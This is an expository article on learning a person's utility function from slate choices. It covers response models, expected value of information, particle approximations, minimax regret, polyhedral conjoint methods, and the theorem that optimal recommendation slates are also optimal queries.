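# Learning a person's utility function from choices among a few options, and how Bayesian elicitation scales to large option sets

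## The basic model of learning utility from choices

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, usually so that a computer system can recommend something or act on the person's behalf. Commonly, the system shows the person a few options and asks which is best. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person likes more. The system keeps a probability distribution over the utility functions the person might have and updates it after each answer, making some functions more probable and others less. It uses the updated distribution to choose the next question and, when the questions stop, to make a recommendation.

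Market researchers ask such questions in conjoint analysis, the study of how buyers trade one product feature against another. Designers of recommender systems use them to find one good item for one user. The mathematics is the same in both cases. The calculation is short enough to write on one page for five items, but parts of it require a great deal of computation for thousands or millions.

### Options, features and utility weights

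The option set contains all N items that the system could recommend. Each item x is a list of d numerical features, such as the rent, floor area and distance to campus of a flat. Categories such as neighbourhood can also be turned into numbers. In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) gave each possible value of a category its own weight when they ran simulations on a database of 187 student rentals with ten features. If a catalogue records no useful features, the d numbers can be coordinates that a model has learned from other users' behaviour. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) describe films and books this way in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*.

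In the linear model a vector w of d utility weights stands for the person's tastes, and the utility of an item is the dot product of the weights and the features:

u(x; w) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

A weight can be negative, as the weight on rent normally is. Utility has to be linear in the weights, but it need not be linear in the raw features. For example, a designer who thinks that the tenth extra square metre matters less than the first can use the logarithm of floor area as the feature.

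Utility has no natural unit, because doubling every weight leaves the person's ranking of the items unchanged. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) therefore expresses weights in money where possible. For Swiss travellers choosing between a train, a car and a proposed high-speed underground line, the weight on travel time corresponds to the number of francs a traveller would pay to save an hour.

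### Slate queries and response models

A slate query asks a person to choose the best of k options. When k = 2, it is a pairwise comparison. Some systems also allow the answer "none of the above."

To learn from an answer, the system needs a response model, which gives the probability of each possible answer for a person with given utility weights. Three response models are standard. S denotes the slate.

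The noiseless model has the person always pick the best option on the slate:

P(x | S, w) = 1 if x has the highest utility in S, and 0 otherwise

The constant-error model gives every option other than the best the same small probability β, which must be below 1/k:

P(x | S, w) = 1 − (k − 1)β if x is the best option in S, and β otherwise

The logistic model makes the chance of a mistake depend on how close the options are. It has one parameter, the noise scale τ:

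P(x | S, w) = exp(u(x; w)/τ) / Σ exp(u(y; w)/τ), with the sum running over all y in S

For two options, the logistic probability of picking x reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/τ)), where Δ is the utility of x minus the utility of the other option. If the better option's utility is higher by τ, the person picks the worse one about 27% of the time. If it is higher by 5τ, they do so less than 1% of the time. As τ shrinks towards zero, the logistic model approaches the noiseless one, and as τ grows, the answers approach random picks. Viappiani and Boutilier write the same formula with a multiplier γ = 1/τ, so a large γ means few mistakes.

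The logistic model also follows from assuming that a random error, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, is added to each option's utility at the moment of choice, and that the person picks the option with the highest total. Arcanjo and colleagues set up the model this way. The formula depends only on the ratio of utility to τ, so a value of τ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities. *GUIDE* (2026), a system that mixes pairwise comparisons with other kinds of question, sets the noise scale at 0.5 on its own utility scale. The same value would imply very different behaviour in a system whose utilities ran from 0 to 100.

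Adding options to a slate leaves the odds between any two existing options unchanged under the logistic model, but can change them under the constant-error model. With β = 0.1, for example, the constant-error model gives the best option odds of 9 to 1 against any one rival on a slate of two and 8 to 1 on a slate of three. Real people may fit neither pattern, and they may work out what they want only while answering, which none of the three models captures.

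### The prior and Bayes' rule

The system needs a prior distribution P(w) over the utility weights before the user's first answer. If other people have already made similar choices, the designer can fit a normal distribution to their weights and use it as the prior for each new user. Without such data, designers usually use a broad normal distribution centred on zero, which makes each weight equally likely to be positive or negative.

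After t answers, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | S₁, w) × … × P(answer t | S_t, w)

The probabilities multiply because the model assumes the answers are independent once w is fixed. A person who gets tired or careless halfway through would violate this assumption.

The response model determines how much each answer changes the probability of each w. Under a noiseless model, an answer rules out every w for which another option on the slate would have been better, and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. A single mistaken answer can therefore eliminate the person's true weights permanently, since no later answer can raise a probability of zero. Under a constant-error model with β = 0.1, an answer to a pairwise comparison only makes the disfavoured weights nine times less likely relative to the others, so later answers can restore them.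 Under a logistic model, the change depends on the difference in utility between the two options. Weights that make the options nearly tied hardly change in probability, and weights that make the chosen option much worse lose almost all of theirs.

### Recommending, regret and the value of a question

If the system had to make a recommendation now, it would choose the item with the highest expected utility under the posterior. In the linear model, the expected value of w·x is E[w]·x, so the system can average the weights once and use that average to score every item.

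The standard measure of how good a recommendation turned out to be is regret:

regret(x; w) = (utility of the person's best item) − (utility of x)

A regret of zero is perfect. Vendrov and colleagues subtract the two terms in the opposite order, so their regret is zero or negative, but its size is the same. In a simulation, the researcher invents the person's weights and can compute regret exactly. With a real person, nobody knows the true weights, so the researcher has to estimate regret or replace it with something observable.

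The value of a question follows from what the system would recommend after each possible answer. The expected value of information (EVOI) of a slate S is

EVOI(S) = Σ P(x chosen) × (best expected utility after x is chosen) − (best expected utility now)

where the sum runs over the options x in S. It can't be negative, since the system is free to ignore the answer and recommend what it would have recommended anyway. It is zero when no answer would lead to a better recommendation.

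This is a narrower goal than learning as much as possible about the person. If every flat in the database had the same floor area, a question that pinned down the weight on floor area would remove a lot of uncertainty but improve no recommendation. Vendrov and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring EVOI to measures of pure information gain. Information gain is still used, however, and often takes less computation. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) scores questions by their expected reduction in the entropy of the posterior, a measure of how spread out it is.

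The system picks a slate with high EVOI, the person answers, and the system updates the posterior. This repeats until the person wants to stop or the highest available EVOI is too small to justify another question. The system chooses each slate myopically, as if the question were the last. Planning the full sequence of questions would do better in principle, but Viappiani and Boutilier call it impractical for all but trivial problems.

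### Five items worked through

Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate the method with five items and two features. The two utility weights are w and 1 − w, so the person's utility function depends on a single unknown number between 0 and 1. The prior is uniform, meaning that every value of w is equally likely.

| Item | Features | Utility | Expected utility at the start | Best item when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
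| x1 | (0.35, 0.68) | 0.68 − 0.33w | 0.515 | 0.167 to 0.466 |
| x2 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.2 + 0.7w | 0.550 | 0.466 to 0.667 |
| x3 | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 − 0.75w | 0.375 | below 0.167 |
| x4 | (1, 0) | w | 0.500 | above 0.667 |
| x5 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.3 + 0.2w | 0.400 | never |

The average of w is 0.5, and substituting this into each option's utility gives its expected utility. The best first recommendation is x2, which has the highest expected utility, 0.55. It is a compromise that is the true favourite for only a fifth of the possible values of w but is rarely a terrible choice.

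Suppose the system asks "x1 or x4?" and the person answers without error. The two items are equally good when 0.68 − 0.33w = w, so w = 0.68/1.33, or about 0.511. The person picks x1 if their w is smaller than this and x4 if it is larger.

If the answer is x1, which has probability 0.511, the posterior is uniform between 0 and 0.511 and the average of w drops to 0.256. The best recommendation is x1, with an expected utility of 0.596. x3 is second at 0.558, and x2, the best recommendation before the answer, falls to 0.379. If the answer is x4, which has probability 0.489, the average of w rises to 0.756 and the best recommendation is x4 at 0.756, slightly ahead of x2 at 0.729.

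Before the person answers, the expected utility of the eventual recommendation is

0.511 × 0.596 + 0.489 × 0.756 ≈ 0.674

and the EVOI is 0.674 − 0.550 = 0.124.

That is most of the possible gain. With the exact value of w, a system could always recommend the true favourite, whose utility averages about 0.684 over all values of w. Expected regret is therefore about 0.134 before the question and 0.011 after it.

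No other pair of items does better, although several come close. The worst of the ten pairs is x1 against x3, with an EVOI of 0.072, because five times out of six the person picks x1 and the system learns little. The pair x3 against x5 does surprisingly well, at 0.123. Nobody has x5 as a favourite, but the question is almost as good as the best one because it also splits the range of w near the middle, at 0.474. If the person picks x3, the system then recommends x1, which wasn't on the slate. Answers about a few items carry over to all the others because the same weights determine every utility, and learning utilities for a large option set depends on this.

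Errors in the answers reduce the value of the question. With constant error β = 0.1, the EVOI of "x1 or x4?" falls from 0.124 to 0.091. With logistic noise at τ = 0.1 it falls only to 0.112, because most mistakes then happen when the two items are nearly equal and choosing the worse one loses little utility. At τ = 1 it falls to 0.010, because the utilities of x1 and x4 never differ by more than 0.68, so even a person with the strongest preference picks the better one only about two times in three.

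The same five items show what the probabilities add. An older approach to uncertain preferences uses no distribution and recommends the item with the smallest worst-case regret over all w still possible. Here that item is x5, whose regret never exceeds 0.5. But x5 is not the best option for any possible w, and it has the second-lowest expected utility of the five. The worst-case approach needs no prior, which helps when none is available, but it has no natural way to handle answers that may be wrong.

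### Particles

With one unknown weight and noiseless answers, the posterior is an interval and is easy to compute. But a bell-curve prior multiplied by a logistic likelihood is no longer a bell curve, so with ten weights and logistic answers the posterior has no simple formula and the system has to approximate it.

The usual approximation replaces the distribution with a list of particles, which are sampled utility functions that each carry an importance weight (separate from the utility weights w). After each answer, the system multiplies each particle's importance weight by the probability that a person with that utility function would have given that answer, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The following table shows this update for five particles in the example above, each with a starting weight of 0.2, after the person picks x1 over x4 under logistic noise with τ = 0.1.

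| Particle (value of w) | Utility of x1 | Utility of x4 | Probability of picking x1 | New importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.647 | 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.389 |
| 0.3 | 0.581 | 0.3 | 0.943 | 0.369 |
| 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.5 | 0.537 | 0.210 |
| 0.7 | 0.449 | 0.7 | 0.075 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 0.383 | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

The weighted average of w is now 0.277, and x1 is the best recommendation. The system uses the same list of particles to compute EVOI. For each possible answer, it reweights the particles as if that answer had been given and finds the best item.

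After several answers, most particles have importance weights close to zero and contribute almost nothing. A common way to detect this is to check for a low effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared importance weights. In the table it has dropped from 5 to about 3.0. Burnat's system resamples when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles. It draws a new list from the old one in proportion to the importance weights, then sets all the weights equal. Resampling alone only copies existing particles. Viappiani and Boutilier instead generate new particles from the current posterior, which is slower but adds new values of w in the regions that are now most probable.

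### Three costs that can grow

Three separate costs decide whether any of this is practical, and a method that lowers one of them may do nothing for the others.

The size of the option set most directly affects the time needed to compute the next question. With N items, m particles and slates of k items, Vendrov and colleagues estimate that computing the expected value of information (EVOI) of one slate takes on the order of N × m × k² steps, because the system must find the best of the N items for every possible answer. For a million items, 500 particles and pairwise comparisons, that is about two billion steps for each candidate question, and there are about 500 billion possible pairs.

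Updating the posterior after an answer takes one small calculation per particle, regardless of the catalogue size N. But the number of particles needed can grow quickly with the number of answers. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that, in a fairly general setting, reweighting samples from one distribution to represent another takes roughly exp(D) samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the second distribution differs from the first. If answers are noiseless and each halves the remaining probability, D grows by log 2 with every answer, so the number of particles needed doubles. After fifteen such answers, it takes about 33,000 particles drawn from the prior to have, on average, one that is consistent with every answer.

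Having more features makes this worse. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) reviews results in which a single particle ends up with nearly all the importance weight unless the number of particles grows exponentially with the dimension. It also shows, for a model with Gaussian noise, that the required number rises when the data are more precise or the prior is wider. More accurate answers therefore improve the recommendation but require more particles. But the effective dimension can be much smaller than d if many features hardly matter or the prior already leaves little uncertainty about them.

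Generating new particles along the way avoids the exponential growth but takes time. In Viappiani and Boutilier's simulations with 50,000 particles, reweighting took less than a second, but every four to eight questions the system had to generate new particles, which took 30 to 60 seconds. Their fast approximate methods chose a question in 0.01 to 0.13 seconds on databases of 81 to 506 items, so at that scale updating the posterior was the bottleneck.

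Faster computers don't reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses a counting argument to show that learning a linear utility function from pairwise comparisons to within an error of ε takes at least on the order of d × log(1/ε) answers, even if every answer is correct. This lower bound rises with the number of features, d, and the precision required, but it doesn't depend on N. It applies to learning the whole utility function, and a good recommendation can require far fewer answers. In the five-item example, a single answer removed more than nine-tenths of the expected regret, even though w could still lie anywhere in about half of its original range.

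## Before 2010: value of information and the cost of exhaustive search

### Interviews and standard gambles

Decision analysts measured utility functions for decades without putting probability distributions on them. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard methods in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The basic question is the standard gamble. The analyst gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then asks whether the person would rather have a given outcome in between for certain or take a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The analyst varies p until the person has no preference, and that p is the outcome's utility. When a person's tastes for different attributes are suitably independent, utility is a sum of smaller functions, each covering one or a few attributes, which the analyst can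 measure separately.

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes how many questions it would take to elicit every utility in a prenatal testing decision. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither, and both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Five attributes, including the type of test and the chance of a later pregnancy, combine into 108 outcomes, of which more than 70 are realistic. Each question offers a gamble, which in medicine is typically a pill that either cures or kills the patient. Six gambles narrow the utility of one outcome to a range of about 0.016, so 70 outcomes take 420 gambles.

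Few patients would sit through that. People need training before they can answer such questions, and many still contradict themselves. The utilities measured for one person also depend on the elicitation method and the order in which p is varied. Clinicians often used a single utility function for everyone instead, which led them to recommend prenatal testing to all women over 35.

### A prior over utility functions

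Chajewska and her co-authors treated a new patient's utility function as a random draw from a population instead of measuring the whole function. The prior could come from utility functions that medical centres had already collected for cost-benefit studies.

The expected utility of a medical strategy fits the linear model because it is the sum, over outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. The probabilities are the features x, and the unknown utilities are the weights w.

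Each question is a single standard gamble, which reveals whether the utility of one outcome is above or below a chosen value s. The system picks the outcome and the value of s with the highest expected value of information (EVOI), and can switch to a different outcome after every answer. Although s can take infinitely many values, the paper proves that, for outcomes with independent utilities, the best s always lies at a point where two strategies are equally good. It also proves that the number of strategies worth considering for any one outcome is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree. These results made an exact search for the best next question computationally feasible in that setting.

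The system estimates the expected regret of its current recommendation by sampling utility functions from the posterior, and it stops when this estimate falls below a threshold.

The researchers tested the method on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study, fitting the prior to four-fifths of them and simulating interviews with the rest. With the looser of two thresholds, the average interview took 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average regret was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter one, it took 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average regret fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. Some simulated patients had much higher regret, up to 0.28 under the looser threshold and 0.087 under the stricter one. The test shows how little of a utility function a decision can require, but not how reliably patients would answer, because the stored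 utility functions supplied the answers. The questions did tend to use gambles well away from the point of indifference, which people find easiest to judge.

### Planning the whole conversation

Choosing each question as if it were the last can fail completely. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with seven outcomes, six of which form a ring. The person likes two neighbouring outcomes in the ring, with utilities between 0.9 and 1, and dislikes the other four, with utilities between 0 and 0.1. Each neighbouring pair is equally likely to be the liked one. Each pair also has a decision that produces one or the other of its outcomes with equal probability. A seventh decision always produces the seventh outcome, a safe one with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

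At the start, the safe decision has an expected utility of 0.75 and each risky decision 0.35. If the system asks whether the person likes outcome 1, a "yes" leaves two possible pairs, and the best risky decision is then worth 0.725. A "no" leaves four pairs, and the best risky decision is then worth 0.5. The safe decision is still best either way, so the question has an EVOI of zero. The same is true of every other single question, so a myopic system recommends the safe decision without asking anything. But a system that asks about outcome 1 and then outcome 2 has an expected utility of 0.85, because half the time the two answers identify the liked pair and lead to a decision worth 0.95. In Boutilier's test each question reduced utility by 0.02, so asking both would have been well worth it.

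Boutilier's remedy was to treat the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting in stages without seeing the true state of the world. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. At each stage the system either makes a recommendation, which ends the process, or pays a cost c(q) to ask a question q. The value V of holding a posterior P is then

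V(P) = max { best expected utility under P, max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r) V(P after r) ] }

where the sum runs over the possible answers r, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. Because V appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of every question that might follow it. A system that could solve this equation would ask the best possible sequence of questions and stop at the right moment.

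Nobody can solve this equation exactly for problems of realistic size, because it has to hold for every probability distribution over a continuous space of utility functions, and the set of gambles is continuous too. Boutilier approximated V with quadratic functions trained in advance. For four outcomes and six decisions, the main stage of training took about 3.3 hours on a 2002 desktop computer. For 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, it took about 38 hours (240,000 updates at 0.57 seconds each). Choosing a question afterwards took only hundredths of a second, but the approximation was inaccurate enough that the system often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions. Most later work kept the myopic rule, although researchers have returned to planning ahead several times.

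### Minimax regret

Both of these methods need a prior. Minimax regret, the worst-case rule that picked x5 in the five-item example, does without one. With W as the set of all utility weights consistent with the answers so far, the system recommends the item x with the smallest maximum regret:

MR(x) = max over w in W of [ utility of the best item under w − u(x; w) ]

Wang and Boutilier used this rule to guide elicitation in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) extended it to products defined by constraints, such as the permitted configurations of a rental car. Their integer programs search these configurations without listing them.

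The system can also use this calculation to choose a question. The regret of x5 is largest, at 0.5, when w = 1 and x4 is the best item. Under the "current solution" strategy, the system therefore asks the person to compare x5 with x4, which are equally good at w = 0.375. If the person picks x4, the system can recommend x2 and reduce the maximum regret from 0.5 to 0.10. If the person picks x5, it can recommend x1 and reduce the maximum regret to 0.07.

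Boutilier and colleagues described this comparison strategy, but in their experiments they asked simulated users, who never made mistakes, whether a single utility parameter lies above some value. On a car-rental problem with 150 parameters, 80 questions reduced the maximum regret from about 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2%. Choosing each question took 83 seconds on average, but capping the computation at five seconds made almost no difference to the results.

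The main arguments for the method are that it gives a guarantee and that a good prior is hard to get. The maximum regret is an upper bound on the expected loss under any prior over W, so users who accept the recommendation know the most they could lose. Boutilier and colleagues report that procurement clients wanted this guarantee because they did not want to "leave money on the table", even when that was unlikely. Critics find the rule too cautious, since a very unlikely w can determine the recommendation. Boutilier and colleagues reply that this matters less when further questions can quickly lower the bound.

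Wrong answers are a more serious problem. Suppose a person with w = 0.9 clicks x5 by mistake when comparing it with x4. The system infers that w is at most 0.375 and recommends x1, with a calculated maximum regret of 0.07, but the true regret is 0.52. The error may go undetected because these strategies only ask questions where either answer would be consistent with the earlier ones, so no later answer can contradict the mistake. Viappiani and Boutilier, who developed versions of their own method for both frameworks, call noisy answers the main limitation of minimax regret.

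### Polyhedral methods

Market researchers wanted short questionnaires for a different reason. Companies were using conjoint analysis to screen many product features, but web respondents lost patience quickly, as Toubia, Simester and colleagues note in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2004), Toubia, Hauser and Simester proposed choosing each question based on the geometry of the set of weights still consistent with the person's earlier answers.

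With linear utility, the answer to a pairwise comparison places the weights on one side of a flat boundary. After several answers, the possible weights form a polyhedron, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A good question cuts it roughly in half and leaves two compact pieces instead of long thin ones. The method builds a pairwise comparison in four steps:

1. Find the polyhedron's analytic centre, the point with the greatest geometric mean distance from the faces.
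2. Fit an ellipsoid around that centre and find its longest axis, along which the weights are most uncertain.
3. Take the two points where this axis meets the surface of the polyhedron. Each is a possible set of utility weights.
4. For each set of weights, find the product that a person with those weights would choose on a fixed budget. Feature prices come from the analytic centre, so that the two products are about equally attractive there.

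For a slate of four, the method uses the two longest axes. It assembles products from features, so its running time does not depend on the number of items in a catalogue, but it can also waste questions. Boutilier and colleagues found that a simple related method, which always halves the widest remaining range, did poorly because it explored parts of the utility space that were irrelevant to the available products.

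The 2004 simulations show how much the results depend on accurate answers. Each simulated respondent answered 16 questions, each offering four products. The researchers compared polyhedral questions with random ones, a fixed balanced design, and a design tuned on an earlier group of respondents. For every result in the table below, they estimated the weights with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which uses everyone's answers to improve each individual estimate. The figures are errors in these estimates, so lower is better. In the noisy conditions, the average weights were one-sixth as large relative to the noise.

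| Answers | Tastes across people | Random | Fixed | Tuned on earlier group | Polyhedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Varied | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.611 | 0.570 |
| Accurate | Similar | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.418 |
| Noisy | Varied | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.883 | 0.928 |
| Noisy | Similar | 1.027 | 0.964 | 1.018 | 1.033 |

Of the methods compared, polyhedral questions performed best when answers were accurate and worst when they were noisy. An early wrong answer removes the person's true weights from the polyhedron, so the method bases all its later questions on the wrong weights. A fixed questionnaire avoids this problem because its questions don't depend on earlier answers.

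Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) acknowledged the problem in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*. They also pointed out that the original method has an implicit prior, since it treats all weights in the starting polyhedron as equally likely. Their revised version allows for response errors and informative priors, which brings it close to the Bayesian approach. Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) instead kept the geometry and assumed that only a limited number of answers are wrong.

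Work on the error-free version continues. According to Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, nobody had shown that the classical method always narrows the polyhedron to a single point. In each round, their alternative plans one cut for each dimension of the polyhedron, all at right angles to one another, and constructs a pair of products to produce each cut. They prove that the polyhedron's diameter shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, and describe this as the first such rate for a deterministic polyhedral method. In their numerical tests with linear utility, the new method converged about as fast as the old one, so its main advantage is the proven rate. A fixed catalogue may not contain the pairs of products that the planned cuts require.

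*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) proves convergence for a related problem, learning how much a person values different amounts of money. Its method finds the amount whose utility is most uncertain and chooses a gamble that halves the uncertainty there. Wei and colleagues explicitly assume in their guarantee that every answer is correct, and they describe Bayesian methods as the complement that handles errors.

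### What exhaustive search costs

Bayesian methods can recover from wrong answers, but choosing the best slate exactly is expensive. The cost has three parts:

- N items form about N^k/k! different slates of k items.
- Each slate has k possible answers.
- For each answer, the system reweights its m particles and computes the average utility of all N items to find the best one, which takes about N × m steps.

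Multiplying these and dropping the constant k! gives a total of order

N^k × k × (N × m) = N^(k+1)·k·m

A count of N × m × k steps per slate assumes that the system has already stored the utility of every item under every particle and computes the answer probabilities once per slate. Recomputing them for every item adds another factor of k, which gives the N × m × k² steps in the estimate by Vendrov and colleagues.

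The table shows the cost of choosing one pairwise comparison with 500 particles on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

| | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 499,500 | about 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Steps per pair | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Total steps | about 5 × 10¹¹ | about 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Time for one question | about 8 minutes | about 16,000 years |

A thousand times as many items requires a billion times as much work. Just counting through the pairs of a million items, without evaluating any, would take over eight minutes. Larger slates also take longer, and choosing the best slate of three from a thousand items takes almost three days. Looking two questions ahead takes about 16 years for pairs from a thousand items, because the system must repeat the whole search after each possible answer to each possible first question.

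With linear utility, the system can score every item using the average weights, which replaces N × m steps with about (N + m) × d for items with d features. With ten features, this shortcut takes about 15 seconds for a thousand items, which is nearly usable, but about 300 years for a million. Even a machine a million times faster would need almost three hours per question for a million items.

Viappiani and Boutilier therefore say that optimising EVOI directly during a live conversation is infeasible except in simple cases. Until 2010, designers relied on heuristics that did not guarantee a good question. That year, Viappiani and Boutilier published a theorem that removes one factor of N from the search.

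## 2010: why the best slate to recommend is the best slate to ask about

A slate of options can be a recommendation, a question, or both. When an online shop shows three products, a click may lead to a purchase or only to better suggestions. The shopper can leave at any moment, so every slate should contain something worth buying.

These two uses seem to conflict. A system should recommend options that will probably please the person, but to learn about them, it should show options that separate people with different tastes, even if few people want some of those options. Computer scientists call this the tension between exploitation and exploration. The five-item example seems to confirm the conflict, because the question "x3 or x5?" has almost the highest expected value of information (EVOI) of any pair, yet x5 is nobody's favourite.

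In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that if people answer without error, the best slate of k options to recommend is also a best slate of k options to ask about.

### How good a slate is as a recommendation

The theorem needs a measure of how well a slate serves someone who will take one option from it. The expected utility of selection (EUS) is

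EUS(S) = Σ P(person picks x) × (expected utility of x after they pick x)

where the sum runs over the options x on the slate. If the person never makes a mistake, EUS is the average, over the posterior, of the utility of the best option on the slate.

Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate it with four laptops and two equally likely kinds of user: video editors, who care only about processor speed, and travelling executives, who care only about battery life.

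| Laptop | Battery life (utility to a traveller) | Speed (utility to an editor) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

B and C have the highest individual expected utilities, so a system that ranks laptops one by one and shows the top two will show B and C. An editor takes B and a traveller takes C, and each gets a utility of 0.6, so the slate's EUS is 0.6. The slate of A and D has an EUS of 1 because it contains the perfect laptop for each kind of user, although neither is the best single recommendation.

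Ranking items individually can choose a poor slate because it ignores overlap. A second option adds value only for people who prefer it to the first, and B and C are such similar compromises that showing both adds little. If a person picks from the slate completely at random, showing the top k items is optimal, because EUS is then the average of the options' expected utilities.

All six pairs of laptops are equally good questions. Any answer reveals which kind of user the person is, so the system can then recommend a laptop with a utility of 1, which gives every pair an EVOI of 0.45. B and C are therefore a best question, even though they are the worst of the six pairs to recommend. The theorem guarantees that the slate with the highest EUS is a best question, but not that every best question is a good slate to recommend.

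### The theorem and its proof

The proof compares EUS with the first part of the EVOI formula, known as the expected posterior utility (EPU):

EPU(S) = Σ P(person picks x) × (best expected utility after they pick x)

A slate's EVOI is its EPU minus the best expected utility available now. The amount subtracted is the same for every slate, so the slate with the highest EPU also has the highest EVOI.

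Suppose answers are noiseless, and let S* be a slate with the highest EUS of all slates of k options. Then S* also has the highest EPU of all such slates, and EUS(S*) = EPU(S*). The proof has three steps.

**1. A slate's value as a question is at least as high as its value as a recommendation.** After each answer, EUS uses the utility of the option the person picked, and EPU uses the utility of the best item in the whole option set. The picked option belongs to that set, so its utility can't be higher than the best item's. Hence EPU(S) ≥ EUS(S) for every slate S.

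**2. Any question can be turned into a recommendation slate that is worth at least as much.** Given a slate S, form a new slate T(S) by replacing each option with the item the system would recommend if the person picked that option. EPU(S) is the expected utility when the person picks from S and receives the replacement for their pick. EUS(T(S)) is the expected utility when the person sees all the replacements and takes the best one. Whatever the person's utility weights are, the best replacement is worth at least as much to them as the one they would have received, so EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S).

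**3. A better question than S\* would lead to a contradiction.** If some slate S of k options had a higher EPU than S*, then

EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S) > EPU(S*) ≥ EUS(S*)

so T(S) would have a higher EUS than S*, which by assumption has the highest. No such S exists.

The equality follows from the same inequalities, because EUS(S*) ≥ EUS(T(S*)) ≥ EPU(S*) ≥ EUS(S*). Two answers may lead to the same replacement, which leaves T(S) with fewer than k items. With noiseless answers, adding any item to fill the gap can't lower the slate's EUS.

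The proof doesn't use the linear model or any particular prior. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) and *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) give versions for utility functions of any shape.

The table shows both values for every pair in the five-item example, where the best expected utility before any question is 0.550.

| Pair | EUS | EPU | EVOI | Slate after replacement |
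|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.123 | x1, x4 |
| x1, x3 | 0.521 | 0.622 | 0.072 | x2, x3 |
| x1, x4 | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.124 | x1, x4 |
| x1, x5 | 0.536 | 0.646 | 0.096 | x1, x4 |
| x2, x3 | 0.654 | 0.662 | 0.112 | x1, x4 |
| x2, x4 | 0.567 | 0.658 | 0.108 | x1, x4 |
| x2, x5 | 0.560 | 0.631 | 0.081 | x2, x3 |
| x3, x4 | 0.661 | 0.669 | 0.119 | x1, x4 |
| x3, x5 | 0.507 | 0.673 | 0.123 | x1, x4 |
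| x4, x5 | 0.556 | 0.662 | 0.112 | x1, x4 |

The worst question, "x1 or x3?", has an EPU of 0.622. The best recommendation is x2 if the person picks x1 and x3 if they pick x3, so the replacement slate is x2 and x3. Its EUS of 0.654 exceeds 0.622, as step 2 requires. A second replacement gives x1 and x4, with an EUS of 0.674. A third changes nothing, and x1 and x4 have the highest values in both columns.

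The theorem guarantees only that the slate with the highest EUS also has the highest EPU. Below the top, the two rankings are weakly related. The pair x3 and x5, for example, has the lowest EUS of the ten and nearly the highest EPU. A designer who used EUS to rank mediocre questions would therefore often rank them wrongly.

### What follows from the theorem

Maximizing EUS takes less computation because EUS depends only on the utilities of the k options on the slate. The system no longer has to search all N items after each possible answer, so an exact search takes on the order of N^k·k·m operations instead of N^(k+1)·k·m. On the imaginary computer that needed eight minutes to choose a pair from a thousand items, the search now takes half a second. For a million items, it takes about six days instead of 16,000 years. That is still too slow for a conversation, but EUS also has a structure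 that lets faster algorithms avoid checking every slate.

When answers are noiseless and only one question is left, a system also gains nothing by asking about imaginary products. If a question includes a product that doesn't exist, the system can replace each option with the best real item to recommend after the user chooses that option. By steps 1 and 2, the resulting slate is at least as good a question. The standard gambles and polyhedral methods of earlier decades both relied on invented options, which behavioural researchers often criticise because people find them hard to judge.

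The equality of EUS and EPU also means that after the person answers the best question, the best recommendation is the option they have just picked. They can take that option if they like it, so the system doesn't need separate phases for asking and recommending.

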